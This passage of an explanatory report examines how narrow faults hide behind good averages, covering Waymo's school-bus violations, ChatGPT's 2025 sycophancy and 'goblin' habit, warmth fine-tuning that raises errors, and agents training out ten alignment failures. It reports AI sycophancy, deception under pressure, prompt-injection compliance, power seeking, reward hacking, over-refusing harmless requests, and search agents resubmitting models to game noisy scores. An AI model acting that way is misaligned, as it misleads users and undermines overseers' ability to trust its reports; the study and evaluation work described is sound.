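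The recall query is not a finding that the repair was inadequate. The NTSB's inquiry, which opened in January 2026, is also unfinished. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it was expected to take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a final report in early 2027.

### How a low average can hide a fault

A car's overall failure rate is a sum over the situations it meets:

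overall failure rate = Σ (share of encounters in situation s) × (failure rate in situation s)

Suppose one traffic encounter in 10,000 involves a stopped school bus, and the car fails in 20% of those encounters. These failures add 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002, or 0.002 percentage points, to the overall error rate. A developer who looked only at that rate could easily mistake the increase for random variation.

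The total can even improve while the fault gets worse. In this invented example, an update makes the car slightly better at everything except buses:

| Situation | Share of encounters | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | 0.01% | 20% | 40% |
| Everything else | 99.99% | 0.010% | 0.007% |
| Overall | 100% | 0.012% | 0.011% |

The car now fails twice as often at buses, yet a company whose acceptance criterion covered only the overall rate would release the update.

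Ordinary driving is also a slow way to test rare situations. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free tests, and each would have to be an encounter with a stopped bus. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a stopped bus, that means 30 million encounters of all kinds. Staged tests would require far fewer encounters, but staged buses may differ from real ones in ways that matter.

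Waymo's fleet is large enough to avoid much of this problem. The company says it safely handles thousands of school bus encounters every week. Even if many of those buses are not stopped, Waymo could probably collect 3,000 encounters with stopped buses within weeks or months, and it probably already has the data to measure how often its cars pass them.

### The acceptance rule in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is an international standard for harm that a vehicle causes when no part is broken, for instance because its software misjudges a scene. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) distinguish the average risk that a technology poses to society, such as the rate of fatal accidents, from the risk in a single scenario. Such standards are meant to limit both.

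They set out the standard's procedure roughly as follows:

1. Identify each hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, such as braking for no reason. Drop a behaviour only if every hazard it could lead to is either generally controllable or harmless.
2. Set an acceptance criterion for the risk that remains from each behaviour, usually by comparison with a benchmark.
3. Search for weaknesses in the design and for the conditions that trigger them, and change the system if necessary.
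4. Choose test methods, and give each a validation target, a pass mark that would show that the criterion has been met.
5. Test known dangerous scenarios, then look for unknown ones, for example through long-term driving.
6. Decide whether to release the vehicle, and continue to monitor it in use.

In Betschinske and colleagues' model of the standard, a developer must derive a separate criterion and target for each hazardous behaviour, so a good result on unnecessary braking can't make up for a bad one on school buses.

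The standard's worked example is automatic emergency braking. The system must not brake without reason more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers cover a billion kilometres a year and have 1,000 such collisions, the limit is one false alarm per million kilometres. A developer would then need about three million kilometres of driving without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit. Developers can also add a safety factor, which lengthens the test.

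If passing a stopped school bus counts as a hazardous behaviour, the acceptable rate depends on the benchmark. Human drivers do it often. The Austin district records just over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers. A self-driving car that broke the law slightly less often than people do would meet a human benchmark. But the standard also requires developers to consider relevant legislation when they set the criterion, which points to a stricter limit.

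Betschinske and colleagues also reviewed ways to reduce road testing. Several looked promising, but all had substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### Keeping a separate estimate for each situation

A developer can also use data from cars in service to estimate a failure rate for each situation. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a method for doing this with one learned component at a time, such as the network that detects pedestrians. The developer divides the operating conditions by features such as rain, wind and time of day. Three features with two values each give eight situations. Each observed success or failure updates the estimates only for the situations in which it could have happened.

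With the usual starting assumptions, n tests and k failures in a situation give an estimated failure rate of

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

and an uncertainty of 2/(n + 2), on a scale where 1 means no evidence at all. Suppose a detector has made no mistakes in 9,998 daytime tests and two mistakes in eight night-time tests. The daytime estimate is 1 in 10,000, with an uncertainty of 0.0002. The night-time estimate is 3 in 10, with an uncertainty of 0.2. If the developer pools all 10,006 tests, the estimate is about 3 in 10,000, which conceals both the high failure rate at night and the lack of night-time tests.

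The method can also combine the separate estimates into an overall one, weighting each by how often its situation occurs, as in the sum above. Herd and colleagues applied the method to an object detector trained on a large set of driving images, to compare the method's estimates with a single pooled failure rate.

But somebody has to choose the situations beforehand. A division by rain, wind and time of day would spread school buses across all eight categories, and each category would look fine. Adding more features helps, but ten features with three values each produce 59,049 situations, most with hardly any data. Herd and colleagues also assume that the failure rate within each situation stays roughly constant, which is not true after a release like Waymo's in August.

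### A good average and a legal duty

When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company also believed the November update had made its cars better than people at handling stopped buses.

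The crash comparison is a reasonable argument for allowing robotaxis on the road. If it is accurate, replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars prevents injuries overall, even if the school bus fault remains. Waymo made a similar comparison after one of its cars struck a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. The car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and Waymo estimated from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Comparing the car with a good driver makes sense in a sudden emergency, because no rule specifies exactly what the car should do.

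The law on school buses, by contrast, states exactly what a driver must do. Few driving rules are this close to a programmer's specification, and anyone with a video can check whether a car followed the law. It also applies to every encounter, so a good accident record does not excuse a driver who passes a stopped bus. The district took the same view when it asked for a guarantee of compliance instead of a better average.

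Waymo's claim to be better than people around buses is more relevant than its crash record, but outsiders can't check it without knowing how many stopped buses its cars encounter. If Austin's 7,000 passes a year are spread evenly over ten months of school, about 3,500 happened in the five months in which Waymo's cars committed 24, or 0.7% of the total. By this rough estimate, Waymo's cars did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus.

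Waymo also stresses that none of the incidents led to a collision, and that its cars could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus. The point about detection is useful evidence, but the lack of collisions is weak evidence, since 24 passes without one are compatible with a collision risk of up to about 12% per pass.

The district's demand for a guarantee also has a weakness, because it amounts to a zero-defect standard, which no test can confirm. But the district also asked Waymo to take its cars off the road for about eight hours on school days, which Waymo could have done at once. This would have prevented violations during those hours, whatever their causes. Like Google's block on the gorilla label, it would have been reliable but had side effects. Passengers would have lost the service at busy times, and some would have travelled with human drivers, who injure more pedestrians according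 to Waymo's figures.

For two later faults, Waymo did change its operations before it had a permanent repair. In April 2026, it made operational changes as an interim remedy for cars that drove onto flooded roads (NHTSA, 2026). In June, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged another recall, for cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. Waymo changed the scope of its operations while it worked on a remedy.

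## Flattery and goblins in ChatGPT: tracing and removing an unwanted habit

A chatbot's developer can respond to a fault within hours by changing the system prompt, or it can bring back an older version of the model. OpenAI did both in April 2025, after an update caused ChatGPT to flatter users. Over the following year, newer OpenAI models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, which the company traced to a reward it had used to train a "Nerdy" personality. The usual tests missed both habits, and OpenAI had no way to delete either one from the weights without changing anything else.

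### An update that rewarded agreement

In early 2025 ChatGPT ran mainly on a model called GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates such a model. It first fine-tunes a pretrained model on good answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal in the total score shapes the finished model's behaviour.

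The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong.

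An invented example shows how a new signal can do this even if nobody alters the old one. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one:

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| User ratings | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total if ratings count for 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total if ratings count for 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

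Giving the ratings more weight leaves less for the main signal. Once the ratings have more than a third of the total weight, the flattering answer scores higher and training makes flattery more common.

The update also changed how the model used memory (information from a user's earlier conversations) and added fresher data. OpenAI reports that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. In the example, the candid answer is still ahead by 0.08 when ratings count for 20%. Suppose the changes to memory and data each add 0.05 to the flattering answer's score. Any one of the three changes alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02.

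This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. Its account doesn't mention retraining the model without one of the changes and measuring the flattery again. The company had seen memory make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Besides complimenting users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Fortune describes a screenshot in which GPT-4o enthusiastically encouraged somebody who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet".

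### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it, so an unlucky combination of changes explains how the fault could arise but not why the company released it. OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and safety evaluations, which were mostly about malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people who still have the old one. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version.

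OpenAI did not require any test for sycophancy before release. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that training had just used as a reward. If users' ratings favour flattery, a more flattering model will do better in such a test, so the result was not an independent check on the new reward.

OpenAI's expert testers, employees who talk to each new model before launch, came closer to finding the problem. Some reported that this model "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

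Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest failure in the episode was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers. The criticism is reasonable, but the testers felt uneasy without identifying a fault, and OpenAI hasn't published how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. A company that withheld every update that bothered somebody would withhold some good ones. OpenAI could instead have responded to the unease with one more test, giving both versions a few hundred prompts in which a user proposes a bad idea and counting how often each version praised it.

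OpenAI had a written requirement to test against. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noting that the document has a whole section on the subject. Adler later argued that OpenAI had not run the right tests, so it didn't know the model was violating its goals. A written requirement offers no protection unless someone measures whether the model meets it.

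### A new prompt, then the old weights

OpenAI reversed the update in a few days:

1. It began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday.
2. By Sunday it had concluded from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt.
3. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder (2025), free users got the old version back before paying users did.

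The new system prompt was a patch that left the model's weights unchanged. Willison published a comparison of the old and new wording. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, while the new one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison later added that, according to OpenAI, the instruction to adapt to the user had not caused the fault, although the comparison suggested it had and an OpenAI employee had blamed the system prompt when he announced the fix.

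OpenAI said the new prompt was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, but gave no figures for its effect. Even if the prompt worked well, that would reveal little about the cause of the flattery, because an instruction not to flatter can counteract a tendency that comes from the weights.

Restoring the old weights was a more reliable patch because millions of people had already used that version and the company's earlier tests of it still applied. But the rollback removed the update's improvements. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list better problem-solving in science and mathematics and better timing when saving memories. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the recent updates had "some very good parts".

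In a conventional program, a developer can often undo one change and keep the others made at the same time. Here, training had mixed the effects of all the changes in one set of weights. To keep the better mathematics without the flattery, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model with a different combination of changes.

A rollback also restores any faults the older version had. Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates for the flattery, and if he was right, undoing the latest one removed only part of the problem. OpenAI claimed only that the restored version was more balanced, and Adler asked soon afterwards whether ChatGPT was really fixed. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admits that the company had concentrated on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction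 and to revise its training methods.

Some users liked the personality that others found excessive, and they thought OpenAI's fix made ChatGPT worse. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, 0.1% of users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. Some of them protested that the newer GPT-5.2 was colder, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to discourage users from forming close relationships with the model.

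### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI had more success tracing the next habit, which it describes in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The account begins with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked for the check to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not give the underlying frequencies, which it did not find especially alarming at the time.

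The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. This time OpenAI compared answers by personality, a setting that let users choose the chatbot's style. One option, called Nerdy, added a system prompt that asked for playful language and told the model not to take itself too seriously. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had only picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

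The playful prompt explained only part of this, because goblin mentions had risen from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected its training and used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers without them. A reward with no such preference would favour each group in about half the datasets.

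The comparison is good evidence that training encouraged these answers, but it doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the reward. Answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI could test this by replacing only the word "goblin" in an answer and scoring the answer again. The result would matter for the repair, because a reward that favours playfulness in general could encourage the model to overuse a different word after it stops mentioning goblins.

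### How the habit reached other models

OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, but it found that mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt during training. For example, if the rate doubled from 80 to 160 mentions per 10,000 answers with the prompt, it might double from one to two without it. Gradient overlap probably explains this, because the same weights produce both kinds of answer.

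OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that can carry a habit from one round of training to the next:

1. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins.
2. The model begins to mention goblins more often.
3. OpenAI reuses some of the model's answers as examples for fine-tuning.
4. A model fine-tuned on those examples mentions goblins even more readily.

When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were justified. The Nerdy personality had first encouraged the habit, and GPT-5.5 never had that personality in ChatGPT. Yet GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison, so the habit no longer depended on users choosing that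 personality.

The evidence doesn't show how much of the increase came from reused answers and how much from the direct effect of the reward on shared weights. To separate the two, OpenAI would have to train one model with the reward but without the reused answers, and another with the reused answers but without the reward.

### Four remedies for the goblins

OpenAI used four remedies, and each affects a different stage:

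| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | The prompt behind two thirds of the mentions | The habit in all other answers |
| Removing the reward | The incentive in later training | Models already trained and answers already saved |
| Filtering the training data | Examples containing the listed words | Other habits that the same reward encouraged |
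| An instruction in the prompt | Some mentions wherever the instruction is present | The habit in the weights |

The company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions then fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. This was the quickest remedy with a visible effect, but everyone who liked the Nerdy style lost it, and it could not reduce the third of the mentions that came from other responses.

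Removing the reward and filtering the data act closer to the cause, but they work only for models that haven't yet gone through the affected training. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. A filter can also remove too much, because a word alone doesn't identify the habit, as the legitimate mentions of frogs show. If OpenAI deleted every example that mentions a pigeon, the model would lose some useful text about birds.

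OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the company added an instruction to the model's prompt. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that the instruction told the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the request. It appeared twice in the prompt. An instruction can fail, unlike Google's block on the gorilla label, and OpenAI published no figure for how often this one does.

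OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the prompt's lines about goblins, for users who want "to let the creatures run free". The command makes sense only if the habit is still in the model's weights, so anyone who runs GPT-5.5 with a different prompt may see goblins again.

### Training models to be warmer

OpenAI investigated both habits after they had appeared. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, instead changed one trait on purpose and measured what else changed. The researchers, at the Oxford Internet Institute, fine-tuned five models: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. They proceeded in four steps:

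1. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers from the model.
2. They had GPT-4o rewrite each answer in a warmer style, with more empathy and informal language, and told it to keep the meaning and the facts the same.
3. They fine-tuned each model on the rewritten conversations, going through the whole set twice.
4. They gave the original and warm versions the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, and compared their error rates.

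The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. Fine-tuning for warmth raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages and does not represent the typical effect.

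*Friendly AI chatbots more prone to errors, new study finds* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a BBC example in which an original model's answer described the evidence for the Apollo moon landings as "overwhelming", while the warm version's answer was that there were "lots of differing opinions" about the missions.

The gap between the two versions depended on what else the user wrote. Ibrahim's team added statements about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model or the stakes of the question. In some tests they also added a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe:

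| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. The higher figure for sadness is more worrying, because a person in distress may be less likely to check the answer. Users' wrong beliefs also made the original models less accurate, so those models were already somewhat sycophantic before the warmth training.

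Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers needed to test whether warmth caused the extra errors. They fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a "cold" style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. They also made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. This largely rules out the conversations and fine-tuning itself as the cause.

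Shorter answers explain little of the effect either. Warm answers averaged 734 characters and the originals 877, but after the researchers adjusted for length, the rise in the error rate was still 6.99 points.

The control has some weaknesses. Cold and warm answers may differ in more than warmth, and for GPT-4o the researchers had to use different training settings for the two styles. GPT-4o may also have changed some facts when it made the answers warmer. The researchers compared 50 randomly chosen rewritten answers with the originals. Even if all 50 were accurate, by the rule of three, up to about 6% of the rewritten answers, or roughly 200, could still contain errors.

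Warmth was also a fault that ordinary testing could miss, because the training could appear to have changed only the models' style. On the MMLU exam and a set of mathematics problems, the warm models generally scored about as well as the originals. Only the smallest model did much worse, losing 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tried asking for warmth in the system prompt without changing the weights. Accuracy again tended to fall, though by less on average and less consistently. When users stated wrong beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and up to 12 for the larger Llama. OpenAI asked for both warmth and honesty in one sentence of its April 2025 replacement prompt, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether that combination avoids the loss of accuracy.

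Commercial developers may train their models more carefully than the researchers did, and real users may seldom combine a factual question with a personal disclosure and a wrong belief. Either would make the study's figures too high for products in use. The researchers suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, as a good therapist does. The trade-off need not be permanent, but developers who want both traits have to measure both.

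### How well the evidence isolates each cause

The Oxford experiment gives the firmest evidence of a cause, because its warm and cold models learned from the same conversations. But it doesn't confirm OpenAI's explanation of the flattery in April 2025, since the researchers used neither user ratings nor reinforcement learning. It shows that sycophancy can also arise in another way.

The goblins were easier to trace because OpenAI could count a word automatically and most of the mentions came from one setting. Comparing personalities pointed to the Nerdy prompt, comparing answers to the same task pointed to the reward, and searching the fine-tuning data showed how later models could pick up the habit. A test that removes the suspected cause is still missing. If a later model trained without the reward and on filtered data doesn't mention goblins, that will support the explanation, provided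 OpenAI tests it without the instruction in the prompt.

Flattery is harder to count. "This is a brilliant plan" may be flattery or a fair judgment, depending on the plan, so somebody has to assess the user's idea as well as the answer. OpenAI had also released several changes together, so it had no group of answers affected by only one of them. Its diagnosis of the flattery is therefore much less certain than its diagnosis of the goblins.

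The goblins also show a limit of error rates. A single mention could be harmless or even charming, as OpenAI concedes, and an answer that contains one can be correct. A grader who marks answers one at a time could pass a thousand without noticing that half of them mention goblins. The fault was how often the word appeared, so someone had to think of counting it.

Automatic monitoring can work well for problems people have anticipated. In June 2025, OpenAI released a version of another model, o4-mini, meant to improve the length of its answers. Within a week, monitoring tools detected a rise in flagged content, and the company withdrew the version.

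After the flattery incident, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. Sycophancy tests, which now include public benchmarks, would probably catch a repeat of April 2025, but they would not have detected frequent mentions of goblins. A developer could search more widely by comparing how often the old and new models use every word. But with 50,000 words and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 2,500 would be flagged by chance alone, and a person would still have to decide which changes mattered.

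## Training away ten failures while checking for side effects

A developer who has a test for a fault such as sycophancy can use it both to block a bad release and to choose between possible fixes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for ways to train ten known faults out of small language models. The agents found a method that reduced each fault, and the improvements carried over to tests not used in the search. This is some of the strongest evidence that targeted training can work on a language model. It is weaker evidence that such training avoids regressions, because the check for side effects could miss a loss of more than ten percentage points.

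### How the agents searched

For each fault, the researchers picked an open model with between two and seven billion weights that had plenty of room to improve. The search then went as follows:

1. Four agents read the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods.
2. Five other agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and described it in writing before trying it.
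3. A separate copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark questions or had a larger model write the training data.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. Another program scored the result, and the agents read one another's scores before their next attempt.

A search lasted up to 48 hours and usually produced between 150 and 220 attempts.

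The winning method for reducing deception shows how an agent can guard against a side effect. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked directly. It may give a false answer if the user offers a $200 tip for a pleasing one, or if the prompt includes a document that places the capital in Sydney. Training the model to ignore all such additions would also teach it to ignore legitimate ones, such as an instruction to answer in a particular format. The agent therefore built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the added statement was true. The model learned to correct the false statement and to continue from the true one. Further examples trained it to keep following harmless formatting instructions.

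In 63% of the agents' methods, a penalty or a set of ordinary examples kept the model close to its original behaviour, much as focal distillation does for image classifiers.

### How much of each fault disappeared

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that training had closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If the score is the share of acceptable answers, this is the proportion by which the error rate fell. A model that goes from 50% to 90% acceptable answers has cut its error rate from 50% to 10%, closing 80% of the gap.

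Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of their results, which is the nth root of the product of n results. If an agent closed 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average would be 0.57, but the geometric mean would be 0.4. If the result on any benchmark doesn't improve, the overall score is zero, so an agent can't get a high score by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

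A second version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), gives the best result for each fault:

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Contradicts its own neutral answer under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
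| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied document does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it lacks the knowledge | 39% |
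| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

These are large improvements for half an hour of training, but in most cases a substantial part of the fault remained. The hallucination result covers only faithfulness to a document in the prompt. This kind of training can't supply facts the model never learned, such as someone's birthday.

An overall score can hide uneven progress. The winning method for sycophancy closed 67.7% of the gap on a benchmark of feedback to users and 33.3% on the ELEPHANT benchmark. Its overall score, the geometric mean of three benchmarks, was 26%, so it must have closed only about 8% of the gap on the third, which tests the model's answers to questions.

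The researchers also kept one benchmark per fault secret from the agents to test whether each fix worked beyond the benchmarks used in the search. For all ten faults, the model trained with the highest-scoring method from the search did better on the secret benchmark than the untrained model. Methods the agents developed on small models also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

A third check used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios meant to provoke a fault and a judge model rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every fault, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

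These checks make simple memorisation an unlikely explanation. But the researchers deliberately chose secret benchmarks that test the same mechanism as the others. For example, lying under pressure is a different mechanism from lying at a user's request, and the deception tests covered only the first. A model that improves by 82% on these benchmarks may still lie on request as often as before.

### Why one benchmark was not enough

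When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their fixes hardly carried over to others. In a separate search on prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the one benchmark it was scored on. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the fault got worse.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team working on a different benchmark. All three teams improved their benchmarks, and the median agent's best method closed between 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap. They then tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks the team had not trained for. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was no more than 0.03 in either direction for any team.

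Training can easily raise a model's score on a single benchmark without removing the fault. The model can learn features specific to that benchmark, such as the form of its attacks. It can also refuse more requests of every kind, because a benchmark of harmful requests does not penalise refusing harmless ones. On HarmBench, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods the researchers accepted. In the worst cases, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

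Training on several benchmarks makes both shortcuts harder but doesn't eliminate them. A model could still raise its score by relying on a feature that all the benchmarks share but that is absent from real use.

### Losses that the rule allows

To catch regressions, Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys instructions such as formatting rules. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three lay entirely below the original model's. They do not state how many methods they rejected for this reason in the ten main searches. In the three-team jailbreak experiment, which also had a limit on refusals, 48 of 453 methods failed.

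The rule can detect only large losses. Suppose the original model follows 160 of the 200 IFEval prompts, or 80%, with a confidence interval from about 74.5% to 85.5%. If the trained model follows 138 prompts, or 69%, the top of its interval is about 75.4%. The two intervals overlap, so the method passes even though the error rate has risen from 20% to 31%. The method would fail only if the trained model followed fewer than about 68% of the prompts.

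Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. They estimate that a loss had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points before the rule caught it, and describe the rule as a guard against collapse. The winning methods did lose some ability:

- IFEval scores fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination.
- GSM8K scores were level or higher for seven faults, but fell by 10 points for reward hacking and 5 for social bias.
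- MMLU scores were level or higher for eight faults.

None of the IFEval losses was large enough to break the rule, but all ten scores fell, which is strong evidence that at least some of the losses were real. If training had no effect on instruction following, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and the chance of all ten falling would be one in 1,024. The true chance is somewhat higher because the results are not fully independent, since they use the same 200 prompts and several share an original model. Even so, random variation is unlikely to explain all ten losses. The deception method had one of the largest losses, even though it included examples meant to protect instruction following.

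The results don't support Anthropic's claim, in its announcement of the study, that the agents had found fixes for all ten faults "without degrading capabilities". The abstract of the report's first version says only that the methods "largely" preserved general ability, which is closer to the evidence.

The researchers could have detected smaller falls with the same 200 prompts. An ordinary test of the difference between two scores would detect a fall of about 8 or 9 points from 80%, because it is less strict than requiring two confidence intervals not to overlap. Comparing the models prompt by prompt can detect even smaller falls. If 18 of the 200 prompts were negative flips and 6 were positive flips, the score would fall by only 6 points, but a split that uneven would rarely happen by chance. With the original rule, the researchers would have needed more than 6,000 prompts to detect a fall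 of 2 points.

More prompts would not reveal harm to abilities that nobody tested. Most of the models trained for warmth, for example, kept their MMLU scores but made more factual errors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may also have harmed abilities they did not measure.

### The best of 150 attempts

The scores in the table are also somewhat too high, because each is the best of many noisy measurements. If an agent tried 150 methods that all truly closed 50% of the gap, and noise gave the measured scores a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would average about 63%, even though that method was no better than the others. Real methods differ in quality, so the actual bias is probably smaller than this.

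A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent tried to exploit noise in the scoring by resubmitting the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One resubmission reached the top three for the fault it was meant to fix, but none became the reported winner.

The Petri audits offer a check on this bias, since the researchers did not use them to choose the winners. For two faults, they audited methods from different parts of the ranking. Lower scores are better:

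| | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Training clearly helped, but the top-ranked methods did about as well as those from the middle of the ranking. Their higher benchmark scores may have come from luck or from quirks of the benchmarks. The small models may also have reached their limit, but four methods per fault are too few to tell. The worst method for reducing deception scored positively on the benchmarks used in the search but made the model more deceptive in the audit.

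The same bias affects the comparison with people. For seven of the faults, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours on each idea for a training method, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for each one. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents had about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as direct. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system that also reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help, so the main result does not depend on a single set-up.

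### Treating the faults together

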